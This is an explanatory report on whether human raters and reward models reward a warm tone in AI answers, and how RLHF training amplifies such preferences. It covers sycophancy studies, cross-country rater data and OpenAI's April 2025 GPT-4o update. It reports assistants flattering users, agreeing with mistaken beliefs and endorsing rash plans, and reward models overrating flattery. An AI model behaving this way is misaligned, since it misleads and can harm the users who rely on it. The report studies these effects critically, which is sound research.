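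About 400 people then used one of the four versions, half of them to discuss political questions and half to get feedback on emails they had written. They found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the baseline. The experiment does not show how much tone contributed to this, because the instructions changed both the assistant's tone and how much it agreed with users.

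The two sycophantic versions were no more popular than the baseline, which already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one test. The strongly sycophantic version agreed 89.5% of the time, but the extra agreement made no detectable difference to the ratings. People may dislike an assistant that is less agreeable than they are used to without wanting a more agreeable one.

### Changing the tone without changing the content

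Researchers need matched pairs of answers, with the same substance but different warmth, to tell whether raters reward warmth regardless of substance. Varying the substance separately also helps them compare the two effects.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 804 people in the United States a dispute from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they are in the wrong. The forum had decided that the user was at fault, but GPT-4o had taken the user's side. Participants imagined being that user and read one AI reply that either supported them or told them they were wrong. Half of the replies were neutral and machine-like in style, and the other half were warm and humanlike.

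Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, report keeping GPT-4o's original reply as the supportive version. GPT-4o then wrote a critical version in the same style, using the arguments that people on the forum had made, and rewrote both versions to sound like a close friend while keeping the content the same. This gave four replies to each of four disputes. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the researchers had told the critical AI to stay polite, so rudeness probably does not explain its lower ratings.

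Participants rated the supportive replies 0.64 points higher in quality on a seven-point scale, and these replies made them much surer that they were right. The friendly style made no significant difference to rated quality or to participants' willingness to use the AI again. It also did not affect how right they felt or how willing they were to apologize.

This is the best evidence that tone matters less than agreement, but it does not show that tone has no effect. The estimate for supportive replies has a margin of error of about a third of a point, and the estimate for tone should be about as uncertain because it comes from the same 804 people. A benefit of a quarter of a point could therefore have gone unnoticed.

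Each participant also read only one reply. Raters who produce preference data usually see two answers side by side, which makes a difference in tone much easier to notice. The students who rated smiling and neutral faces for Krys and colleagues saw both expressions too, though on different people. Showing the same rater two replies with the same content but different tones might therefore reveal a warmth bias that this experiment missed.

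The friendly style did affect moral trust, meaning how truthful, considerate and well-meaning the AI seemed. The preprint's estimates, on a scale from 0 to 7, imply these differences from a critical reply in a neutral style:

| Reply | Neutral style | Friendly style |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 0 | +0.41 |
| Supportive | +0.61 | +0.39 |

A friendly style raised trust in the critical reply by 0.41 points but lowered trust in the supportive one by 0.22. After the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes, the only significant result for style was that its effect on moral trust depended on whether the reply was supportive. Friendliness may help people accept criticism, but it can make agreement look like an attempt to please.

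This matches Sun and Wang's finding that a complimentary chatbot seemed less authentic when it came to agree with people about self-driving cars. Praise also gave participants a stronger sense of human contact (an average of 4.10 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.56 for the neutral chatbot). Participants who felt more contact trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to keep using it.

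Praise may therefore increase trust by making a chatbot seem more like a person. But the evidence that feeling more contact increases trust is weaker than the evidence that praise increases the feeling of contact, because Sun and Wang assigned the chatbot's manner at random but could not assign how much contact each participant felt. People who generally like chatbots might report more contact and more trust. The neutral chatbot was also more formal, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of praise from that of casual language.

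In another experiment for the *Science* study, 801 people read replies in the neutral style. Those who were told that a person had written the replies rated quality 0.64 points higher and moral trust 1.09 points higher than those who believed an AI had written them. A friendly tone did not give the AI the same advantage. Perhaps people discount kind words when they know that a machine produced them.

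### Friendly wrong answers

None of these experiments varied warmth and factual correctness separately. The disputes in the *Science* study had a popular verdict but no provably correct answer, and the discussions of self-driving cars were about opinions. Someone who prefers a supportive reply about a personal dispute might still reject a friendly answer that gets a date or a dosage wrong.

*Flattering to Deceive* (2024) suggests that people react against errors. Some of the 100 participants in its experiment used a model that agreed with them even when this made its answers factually wrong. They relied on it only 58% of the time and said they trusted it less after the task than before, while trust rose in the comparison group. The experiment tested agreement rather than warmth, but it shows that pleasing users does not always win their approval when the answer is false.

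Ordinary preference data cannot easily show whether raters reward a warm tone in itself, because tone and accuracy may be linked in the models that wrote the answers. Training a model to sound warm can make it less accurate, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). Raters who reject such a model's answers might therefore be objecting to the mistakes, while raters who choose them might have missed the mistakes, or noticed them and not cared.

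A direct test would need four answers to each question, all about the same length: warm and correct, plain and correct, warm and wrong, and plain and wrong. Comparing the two correct answers would show whether raters prefer a warm tone when both answers are right, and comparing the warm wrong answer with the plain correct one would show whether warmth can outweigh correctness. Raters should be able to check the answers to some of the questions but not others.

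Such an experiment would need only about 800 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate bias, where raters choose the warmer of two correct answers at a true rate of 55%. If the true rate were 52%, it would need about 4,900.

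## Whether the reward for warmth depends on the rater's country

No published study appears to have tested whether raters in more corrupt countries give less credit for a warm answer. The closest evidence comes from an experiment that varied a chatbot's warmth in six countries and from preference data that record where each rater lives.

### A warm chatbot in six countries

For *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues recruited 400 people in each of Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Participants chatted with GPT-4o in their own language about everyday subjects such as food, and they knew it was an AI.

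The researchers varied the chatbot's warmth separately from other humanlike features. The warm versions expressed empathy, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while the others stayed factual and focused on the task. The humanlike versions had a human name and icon, varied the speed and length of their replies, and wrote informally with emojis. The others had a robot icon and replied quickly in a neutral style. About 100 people in each country used each of the four resulting versions.

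Participants then played a trust game with the chatbot, in which they could send it up to 100 points, worth 2.5 US cents each. They sent almost exactly as much to the version that was both warm and humanlike in design as to the version that was neither (d = 0.002). The data rule out differences as large as d = 0.20.

This is good evidence that a warm manner did not make people in general trust the chatbot with more money. But the result combines all six countries, so a gain in one could have canceled a loss in another. The game is also different from rating answers, because someone might refuse to send the chatbot money and still prefer its answers. Participants knew that the chatbot's goal was to win as many points as it could, and a pleasant chat about cooking gave them little reason to expect it to share.

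The effects seemed to differ between countries. In Brazil, people who used a humanlike chatbot wrote more, said they trusted it more, were more willing to use it again and were more likely to see it as a potential friend. In Japan, only Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' version with a humanlike design and low warmth reduced people's reported trust, willingness to use the chatbot again and sense of it as a friend. These losses therefore do not show that Japanese users dislike empathy. They might reflect a dislike of emojis and informal language, which count as surface warmth, but the delayed replies or the human name could equally be responsible. The gains in Brazil are not specific to warmth either.

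Chance may also explain some of these results. The researchers compared three versions with the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries. About five of these 108 comparisons would look significant even if the chatbot's manner had no effect. With 100 people per version, the margin of error is about 0.28 standard deviations for one country's estimate and about 0.39 for the difference between two countries' estimates. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues rightly call the country results exploratory.

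These six countries are also a poor choice for testing whether warm text works like a smile. When Krys and colleagues had students rate faces, the honesty bonus for smiling was between 0.43 and 0.53 in five of the six countries, including 0.47 in both Brazil and Japan, and close to zero only in India. If people everywhere treated a warm chatbot exactly as they treat a smiling face, we would expect from the honesty ratings an unusual result in India and no difference between Brazil and Japan. The effect of a smile on rated intelligence does differ between Brazil (0.31) and Japan (−0.41), in the same direction as the chatbot results. But a match between two countries could easily be a coincidence, and across all six countries neither warmth nor humanlike design changed how intelligent or competent the chatbot seemed.

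Weaker evidence comes from a survey in twelve countries, described in Tampere University's *New study examines trust in artificial intelligence and its developers* (2026). People who felt more connected to AI when using it also trusted it more, and this held consistently across countries. The link between trust and the perceived competence of the interaction varied more. Similarly, smiling raised honesty ratings of faces in most cultures but raised intelligence ratings in fewer than half. The AI survey shows only an association, though, and people may feel more connected to AI because they already trust it.

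### What preference data from several countries show about tone

Community Alignment is one of the few large preference datasets that record both who made each choice and where that person lives. Its raters come from Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States. Movva and colleagues used it to estimate how much raters differ in what they like, by giving each rater a personal weight for each feature of an answer:

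P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b_i × z + c × l)))

Here z is how much more answer A shows the feature than answer B does, l is the difference in length, and b_i is the weight that rater i gives the feature. The constant a allows for a general preference for whichever answer appears as A, and c is the effect of length. The model estimates the average and standard deviation of raters' weights, on the assumption that the weights follow a bell curve.

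Raters disagreed most about whether an answer should use paragraphs or lists. The average weight for paragraphs was −0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.42. Most raters disliked paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred them.

A focus on personal emotions, empathy and psychological well-being was among the features raters disagreed about least. Its average weight was −0.02 and its standard deviation 0.08, so about 95% of raters had a weight between −0.18 and 0.14. For almost every rater, making one of two evenly matched answers a standard deviation more focused on emotions would change its chance of winning from 50% to between 46% and 53%. Because individual raters differ so little in this preference, countries cannot differ much in it either.

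Movva and colleagues also tested directly whether preferences varied by country. They compared a model in which a feature had the same effect on everyone with one in which its effect could differ between countries, and checked whether the second predicted choices better. Five features passed a strict test:

- prose instead of an outline or a letter template
- traditional, cautious choices that respect authority
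- gradual preparation before taking action
- environmental sustainability
- a lack of emphasis on technological solutions

None of the five is about tone. Raters in this dataset generally liked optimism that leaves out criticism, but it is not among the five, and neither is the focus on emotions.

This is some evidence against large national differences, but not strong evidence. Because Movva and colleagues tested about 30 features, they required a p-value below roughly .0016, so a moderate difference between countries could have failed to reach significance. They also analyzed only English conversations, which probably excluded many raters in Brazil, France and Italy. Most importantly, a single model wrote all the answers that each rater compared, following an instruction to express diverse values, so the answers differed a lot in content but little in style. Raters cannot show a preference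 for a warm tone if the answers all have the same tone. An answer that discusses emotions at length can also have a cold tone.

PRISM is better suited than Community Alignment to studying tone because its answers come from 21 models and vary much more in style. Its raters tended to reject an informal, expressive tone, but that result is an average over people from many countries. Movva and colleagues tested for country differences only in Community Alignment, where tone varied little.

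People within a country can also disagree widely. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduces Community Alignment, describes a survey of 15,000 people, nationally representative of the same five countries. Participants chose among three answers to each of 60 everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel plans. The answers reflected different values, such as tradition or self-expression. In every country, the average participant preferred a balance, but substantial groups favored each combination of values. The survey did not vary tone, but its results suggest that a rater's nationality is not a reliable guide to their taste.

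Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-Aware Conversations*, came closer to using matched pairs. They had OpenAI's o3 model write 48 short conversations between people such as friends, neighbors, or a boss and an employee, then checked the replies and edited some of them. Each conversation ended with five possible replies that gave the same message in different styles. In one conversation, a friend explains that failing an exam led to a better study routine, and the replies range from boastful to humble. Raters from eight countries chose the most appropriate reply.

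Dutch raters favored directness and Japanese raters favored politeness, as earlier research would predict. The preferred style also depended on the relationship. Indian raters, for example, thought gratitude more appropriate at work than within the family. If this carries over to AI, raters in the same country may want different tones from an assistant depending on whether they see it as an employee or a friend.

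The study had only three raters per country, too few to represent a nation, and the conversations were between imagined people, not between a user and an AI assistant. Havaldar and colleagues also asked five AI models to choose the best reply for each country. About 64% of the models' choices for the United States and 49% of those for India fell within the range that local raters accepted. The range was wider where the three raters disagreed more, so the two percentages are only roughly comparable. Still, a developer that replaced its raters with AI judges might get judgments closer to American than to Indian taste.

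### Who the raters are

Developers seldom publish their raters' nationalities, and the best-known figures are old. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that 22% of the raters for InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT, were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, with 5% each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. These percentages come from a voluntary survey that only 19 raters answered, so 22% means four people. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), 30% of the raters who answered a similar survey were Filipino.

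Newer projects can be much larger. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset from the chip company Nvidia that used more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Different groups handled different kinds of task. Programming raters needed work experience in software engineering, and raters of answers in languages other than English had to be fluent in them. A developer that adds more programming tasks may therefore unintentionally change the mix of nationalities among its raters.

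Raters' nationalities may matter less than these figures suggest, because developers choose and instruct their raters. OpenAI compared candidates' rankings of answers with those of its own researchers and mostly hired people who agreed at least 75% of the time. Someone from Dhaka who passed this test probably had tastes closer to those of OpenAI's staff than a typical person from Dhaka would. OpenAI also told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness when producing training data, and to reverse that order in the final evaluations. An instruction like this could easily affect the reward for a friendly wrong answer more than a rater's country does.

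Developers also discard some disagreements. Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgments of each pair of answers, kept the three that agreed most closely, and dropped the pair if even those three differed widely. This removes careless ratings, but it can also remove a minority's real preference. For example, if four raters from one country like a warm answer and a fifth from another country finds it insincere, this method discards the fifth judgment.

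### How a change of workforce could change the reward

If people respond to warm text as they do to smiling faces, which is untested, the smile experiment can illustrate how much the mix of raters might matter. Krys and colleagues report no figures for Bangladesh or Uruguay, but they cover the other eight nationalities in the InstructGPT survey. The average honesty bonus across those eight, weighted by number of raters and using the mean of the two Indian samples, is 0.50, the same as for the United States alone. The Filipino bonus was 0.70 and the Indian average was about −0.03.

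If every 0.10 of honesty bonus made raters one percentage point more likely to choose the warmer of two equally good answers, Filipino raters would choose it 57% of the time and Indian raters about 50%. The table shows how many points a reward model would add for warmth in each case. The last column shows how often a warm wrong answer would beat a plain correct one if correctness added only 0.10 to the score, as in the earlier example of a subject where raters can hardly spot errors.

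| Raters | Honesty bonus for a smile | Choose the warmer answer | Score added for warmth | Warm wrong answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Filipino | 0.70 | 57% | 0.28 | 54% |
| InstructGPT mix | 0.50 | 55% | 0.20 | 52% |
| All Indian | −0.03 | 50% | 0.00 | 48% |

In this example, moving the work from Manila to Mumbai would make the correct answer the more likely winner. All the percentages except the smile figures are made up. The Indian figures are doubtful because the honesty scale was unreliable in both Indian samples.

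A developer could not get the same result by looking up each country in a corruption index. The Philippines ranked as more corrupt than India in 2010, so the general trend in the smile data predicts a smaller bonus in the Philippines than in India, but the actual bonus was far larger.

### Why the existing data cannot settle the question

Even a perfect experiment in six countries would probably miss a link between corruption and raters' preference for warmth, because each country counts as a single observation, however many raters it has. With six countries, the correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. The correlation between corruption and the honesty bonus for smiles had a magnitude of 0.53. If the true correlation for text were 0.5, a six-country experiment would have about a one in six chance of detecting it. An 80% chance would require about 29 countries.

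In an earlier part of their research, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had 1,100 people in ten countries rate how humanlike a chatbot seemed. The ratings correlated at 0.52 with a country's cultural distance from the United States, but with only ten countries the correlation was not statistically significant (p = .127).

Those ratings also show why it isn't enough to ask people in each country how much they like a warm chatbot. On a five-point scale, people in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Mexico and Nigeria gave the chatbot an average of 3.98 for seeming humanlike, compared with 3.29 in Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United States. The first six countries all rank as more corrupt than the other four. But people in some countries may simply give higher ratings to everything, so these averages don't establish that corruption makes people respond more strongly to a chatbot. Having the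 same person compare a warm answer with a plain one avoids this problem.

Raters in different countries may also interpret their instructions differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. If raters in one country tend to read it as "supportive", they will choose warm answers more often, even if they are no more inclined to trust a friendly tone. Consistency checks would not reveal this, because a rater can apply an unusual definition consistently. The smile experiment may have had a similar problem with the word "unnatural".

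Differences between employers can also look like differences between countries. In Nvidia's dataset, one company managed the raters of general, scientific and programming answers, and another managed the raters of answers in languages other than English. The first company's raters usually called one answer clearly better, while the second company's raters more often called one only slightly better. Wang and colleagues think the companies may have trained their raters differently, or the multilingual requests may have been easier, which would make the answers more alike. Someone comparing the two groups of raters could mistake either cause for a cultural difference.

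Working conditions could have a similar effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged stress, for example from also having to label violent or abusive material, may change which answers raters reward. Raters who share an employer would share the stress, so averaging their choices would not remove its influence. This is still a hypothesis without data. If companies send the most distressing work to poorer countries, which also tend to be more corrupt, stress could create or hide a link between corruption and the reward for warmth.

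### The missing experiment

An experiment to answer this question would show the same matched pairs of answers to raters in at least 30 countries. For example, both answers to a question about removing a wine stain would list the same steps, but the warm one might open with "Don't worry, this happens to everyone and it's easy to fix!" and the plain one with a neutral sentence of the same length that adds no information. Some pairs would set a warm wrong answer against a plain correct one. Others would differ only in content, to keep raters from guessing that the study was about tone.

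An exclamation mark that seems friendly in English may seem childish or pushy when translated into another language, so a separate panel in each country should check that the warm version seems friendlier, and by about the same amount as elsewhere. Krys and colleagues made a comparable check of their photographs only in Poland. In countries such as India and Nigeria, where many people use both English and a local language, some raters could judge the pairs in both languages to help separate the effect of language from that of country.

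Researchers should ask some raters which answer is better, others which seems more honest, and others which seems more competent. A smile affects judgments of honesty and intelligence differently, and an overall choice would mix the two effects. All raters should have the same instructions, pay and time limits, except for a random group in each country that gets less time. Including this group would show whether working conditions matter as much as nationality.

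The choice of countries matters as much as their number. Corruption and poverty usually go together, so their effects would be easier to tell apart if the countries included exceptions such as Botswana, which is less corrupt than Italy but much poorer.

The experiment also needs more countries if each one supplies fewer comparisons. Suppose that countries' true win rates for warm answers have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and that their true correlation with corruption is 0.5, positive or negative. With 1,000 independent comparisons per country, random error would reduce the size of the expected observed correlation to about 0.44, and researchers would need about 38 countries for an 80% chance of detecting it. With 300 comparisons per country, they would need about 58 countries. If each rater judged several pairs, each country would need more comparisons, because one person's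 choices tend to resemble each other.

Two additions would fill gaps that the smile experiment left. Raters could also judge smiling and neutral faces, which would most directly test whether people who trust a smile more also give more credit for a warm answer. They could also report their own experience of corruption, such as whether an official had asked them for a bribe in the past year. Researchers could then compare people within one country, where laws, wealth and language differ much less. Detecting a weak correlation of 0.1 between individuals takes about 780 people, so one country would be enough to begin with.

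Comparing only the Philippines and India would be a cheap first step, because the smile figures imply that Filipino raters reward warmth more, while the corruption ranking implies that Indian raters do. If the true win rates for warm answers were 57% and 50%, as in the example above, about 800 independent comparisons in each country would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

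## How training turns a small preference for warmth into a habit

Even if raters only slightly prefer warmth, training can make an assistant warm in nearly every answer. Training raises the probability of the kind of answer raters choose more often, and it can continue until the assistant hardly ever produces the other kind. How far this goes depends partly on a penalty the developer sets and partly on whether the reward model exaggerates what raters like.

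### From a win rate to a score

Voters on Arena chose very positive answers over neutral ones 64% of the time. Stronger models may have written more of the cheerful answers, but suppose that tone alone produced this result. A reward model that fits it must score a warm answer higher than a plain answer with the same content by

ln(0.64 / 0.36) = 0.58

If being more accurate also adds 0.58, a warm but less accurate answer scores the same as a plain but more accurate one, so a friendly opening raises the score as much as correcting the error would.

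### What optimization does with the score

An assistant trained only to maximize its score can drift into odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, and training aims for the highest value of

average score − β × (distance from the original model)

The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when both models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution has a simple form:

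new probability = original probability × e^(score / β) / Z

Z is the sum of original probability × e^(score / β) over all possible answers. Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose 20% of the original model's answers to a request are warm, 80% are plain, and all have equally good content. Plain answers score 0 and warm ones 0.58. With a penalty of 0.5, e^(score / β) is 1 for a plain answer and about 3.2 for a warm one. Out of 100 answers, the 20 warm ones then count as 63 and the 80 plain ones still count as 80, so warm answers make up 63 / 143, or 44%, of the total. With a penalty of 0.1, each warm answer counts about 315 times as much as before, and the warm share rises to 99%.

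The penalty β has such a large effect because dividing the score by β raises the raters' odds to the power of 1/β. Odds of 64 to 36 are 1.78 to 1, so training with a penalty of 1 multiplies the odds of a warm answer by 1.78, and training with a penalty of 0.1 multiplies them by 1.78 ten times over. The table shows the share of warm answers after training for several win rates, each starting from 20%.

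| Raters choose the warm answer | Score added for warmth | Penalty 1 | Penalty 0.5 | Penalty 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | −0.20 | 17% | 14% | 3% |
| 52% | 0.08 | 21% | 23% | 36% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 23% | 27% | 65% |
| 64% | 0.58 | 31% | 44% | 99% |

Strong optimization turns a 55% preference into a 65% share, and a slight dislike into near-total avoidance. These figures apply if training reaches the best solution, but developers may stop earlier. Companies also rarely publish the penalties they use for released assistants.

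Training can make an assistant warmer without making it less accurate if the original model's warm answers are correct as often as its plain ones and the scores for warmth and correctness simply add together. The formula then changes the share of warm answers and the share of correct answers separately. Accuracy is at risk when the original model's warm answers tend to be worse. In the extreme case, the 20% of answers that are warm are all wrong and the 80% that are plain are all correct. With a penalty of 0.1, warm wrong answers fall to 0.4% if correctness adds 1.0 to the score, but rise to 97% if raters can hardly spot errors and correctness adds only 0.10.

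Developers can also use a reward model without training the assistant. In best-of-N sampling, the assistant writes several answers and the user sees only the one with the highest score. If tone is the only thing that affects the score, a warm answer wins whenever the batch contains one. If each answer has a 20% chance of being warm, a warm answer wins in 59% of batches of four and 97% of batches of 16. This would be true even if warmth raised the score only slightly, because only the ranking matters. In practice, other differences between the answers would often outweigh such a small advantage.

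### A theory of amplification

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same formula to explain why assistants often become more sycophantic after training on human preferences. Their central result applies to any behavior that an answer either shows or does not show. With warmth as the behavior, it gives

change in the warm share = p × (1 − p) × (m_warm − m_plain) / Z

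Here p is the original share of warm answers, and m_warm and m_plain are the averages of e^(score / β) among warm and plain answers. In the example with a penalty of 0.5, the share of warm answers increases by 0.2 × 0.8 × (3.16 − 1) / 1.43 = 0.24, from 20% to 44%.

When the original model nearly always answers the same way, the factor p × (1 − p) is close to zero, so training at a given penalty has little to amplify. A weak enough penalty can still make a rare behavior common, but not one that the original model never shows. If only 1% of the original answers are warm, a penalty of 0.5 raises the share to just 3%, but a penalty of 0.1 raises it to 76%.

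A behavior can spread without a high average score. Suppose nine out of ten warm answers are friendly and beat a plain answer 60% of the time, while the tenth is so gushing that it loses 99% of the time. The friendly answers score 0.41 and the gushing ones −4.60, so warm answers average −0.09, slightly below the plain answers' 0. Very weak optimization would make warmth a little rarer. Stronger optimization, with a penalty of 0.5, nearly eliminates the gushing answers and makes the friendly ones more common, raising the total warm share from 20% to 34%. Shapira and colleagues make the general point that a few answers with very high scores can reverse the direction of the change as optimization gets stronger.

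In the same example, warm answers win 54% of comparisons with plain ones but still have the lower average score, because the average depends on log-odds, in which one lopsided loss outweighs several narrow wins. Shapira and colleagues prove that, if the Bradley–Terry formula describes raters' choices correctly, the sign of the average log-odds determines which kind of answer gets the higher average score. A developer who only counts wins could therefore wrongly predict whether weak optimization will increase or decrease warmth.

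The researchers tested how often public reward models favor agreement over correction. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, for example "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score for about 30% to 40% of the questions.

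They then tried best-of-N sampling. Choosing from more answers made the selected answer more likely to agree with the user's mistake on questions where agreement scored higher, and more likely to correct it on the others. The reward model's average scores thus predicted the direction of the change, even though the researchers had measured them on a different model's answers.

The same mathematics applies to tone as to agreement, but the 30% to 40% figure for agreement does not carry over. A reward model that sometimes scores a false answer above a true one might still score warm and plain answers equally. Measuring this would take 64 warm and 64 plain answers to each question, all with the same content.

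Shapira and colleagues suspect that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the request also rates the answers, because that person may share any mistaken belief in the request. Such raters could also favor praise, but for a different reason. "Great question!" compliments the person who asked, not a hired rater judging someone else's question. If so, ratings from ordinary users would reward praise more than hired annotators' ratings would. Nobody seems to have tested this.

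The theory also assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimization. Real reward models learn from limited data, and their own errors can strengthen or weaken the effect.

### Whether reward models exaggerate what raters like

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compared reward models with people on five features of answers: length, list formatting, technical jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. It did not test warmth. For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each one to exaggerate the feature. The same model then rewrote that version to remove the exaggeration, so any side effects of rewriting should appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the scores from four reward models.

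The features had an average correlation of 0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices. On average, the reward models preferred the version with the exaggerated feature, while people mildly preferred the version without it. The researchers describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' choices, which compares the sizes of the correlations but not their signs. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, compared with about 50% for random choices. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half.

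All four reward models were trained on the same public preference data, so the researchers looked there for the cause. When only one of two answers contained jargon, raters had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time; for lists, the figure was 65.5%. A reward model can turn a slight preference like the one for jargon into a strong one, probably because jargon is much easier to detect than good content.

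However, part of the gap between reward models and people comes from how their choices are counted. A reward model always picks the answer with the higher score, however small the difference. If every rater had a 65% chance of choosing a list, a perfectly accurate reward model would pick the list every time, while a majority of three people would pick it 72% of the time. So the finding that reward models picked the list in 89.5% of pairs does not show that they overvalue lists. This objection does not apply to jargon and vagueness, because an accurate reward model would match the majority more than half the time.

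Of the five features, sycophancy comes closest to warmth. In the paper's example, an exaggeratedly sycophantic answer about exercise calls the user's question "insightful" and says little about exercise. The reward models chose sycophantic answers about as often as people did, but they disagreed with the human majority in 41% of pairs. Three general-purpose AI models tested as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) picked the sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who replaces human raters with AI judges might therefore reward flattery more, though all three models are now old.

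### One reward model for raters who disagree

A reward model usually gives an answer the same score no matter who will read it. Suppose half of the raters choose the warm answer 64% of the time and the other half, who mildly dislike warmth, choose it 45% of the time. Together they choose it 54.5% of the time, which gives warmth a score of 0.18. Training with a penalty of 0.1 then raises the share of warm answers from 20% to 60% for everyone. If each group had its own reward model, the first group would get warm answers 99% of the time and the second 3%. The shared model gives neither group the share it prefers, and people who dislike warmth get three times as many warm answers as before training.

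Training can also favor warm answers when most raters prefer plain ones. If 30% of raters choose the warm answer 80% of the time and the other 70% choose it 45% of the time, warm answers receive 55.5% of all choices. Training with the same penalty then makes 69% of answers warm. A strong preference in a minority can outweigh a weak one in the majority because the reward model is trained on the number of choices for each style, not the number of raters who prefer it.

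A reward model sees the request, so it can learn to favor sympathy for someone who is panicking and a plain tone for a question about boiling points. But it can't adapt to different people who send the same request unless it also has information about them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges the problem, noting that 500 million people used ChatGPT every week and that "a single default can't capture every preference".

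### When every answer is warm

Before training, a warm tone may be some evidence that an answer is good. Suppose half of a model's answers are good, and it writes 30% of the good ones and 10% of the poor ones in a warm tone. Of 200 answers, 30 are warm and good and 10 are warm and poor, so a warm answer has a 75% chance of being good.

Now suppose that training raises the score for warmth by 0.58 with a penalty of 0.1, and leaves the content unchanged. The warm share rises to 99.3% among good answers and 97.2% among poor ones. A warm answer then has a 50.5% chance of being good, barely above the 50% chance for an answer of any tone. A smile is likewise weak evidence of honesty if dishonest people smile almost as often as honest ones. Readers who have learned to trust a warm tone from people, or from an earlier version of the assistant, will now trust it too much.

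The habit may also be hard to undo with more ratings of the same kind, because raters can express a preference about warmth only when the two answers in a pair differ in warmth. When 20% of a model's answers are warm, two random answers to the same request differ in warmth 32% of the time. When 99% are warm, they differ only about 2% of the time, so raters who are tired of the friendliness can seldom choose a less warm answer. Comparisons between different companies' models, like those on Arena, avoid this problem as long as the companies' assistants do not all sound alike.

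### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of user ratings affecting an assistant's manner is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it over April 24 and 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described the changes to how the model responded as "subtle". According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model became noticeably more eager to please. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

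OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI thinks these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also thinks the user ratings probably made the problem worse, because they sometimes favor agreeable answers.

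A made-up example shows how a change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores an agreeable answer 0.3 points lower than a critical one, and the thumbs signal scores it 0.4 points higher. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight, the agreeable answer scores 0.23 lower overall, and training with a penalty of 0.1 cuts the share of agreeable answers from 20% to 2%. If the same two signals have equal weight, the agreeable answer scores 0.05 higher, and the share rises from 20% to 29%.

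OpenAI released the update after its automated evaluations looked good and the small number of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of OpenAI's release checks tested for sycophancy. The company decided to trust the users' response over the testers' unease, which it later called the wrong decision.

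On Sunday evening, April 27, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It withdrew only the update, and GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026.

The case supports the theory that rewarding users' approval can make an assistant too eager to please, but it does not isolate that effect because OpenAI changed several things at once. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment. In its first account, the company blamed a focus on short-term feedback, which is a slightly different problem, since a user might enjoy flattery today and regret the advice next month. The harm came mostly from what the model said, such as endorsing rash plans, rather than from its friendly tone. The thumbs ratings could have rewarded both, and OpenAI does not separate them in its accounts.

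### Users who asked for more warmth

Four months later, in August 2025, OpenAI had the opposite problem when it replaced its older models with GPT-5 and many users found the new model cold. Tangermann, in *OpenAI Announces That It's Making GPT-5 More Sycophantic After User Backlash*, reports that the company agreed to bring back GPT-4o just over 24 hours after announcing its removal. OpenAI then made GPT-5 friendlier because users had found it too formal. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* reports that the company promised small touches such as "Good question" and said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Tangermann's headline equates friendliness with sycophancy, but if OpenAI's tests were sound, the change added surface warmth without adding agreement.

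The complaints do not show what most users wanted, because people attached to a model have more reason to protest than people content with its replacement. But the complaints gave OpenAI a reason, independent of any reward model, to add warmth. A company can decide to change its assistant's tone, so a friendlier release is not in itself evidence that raters rewarded friendliness.

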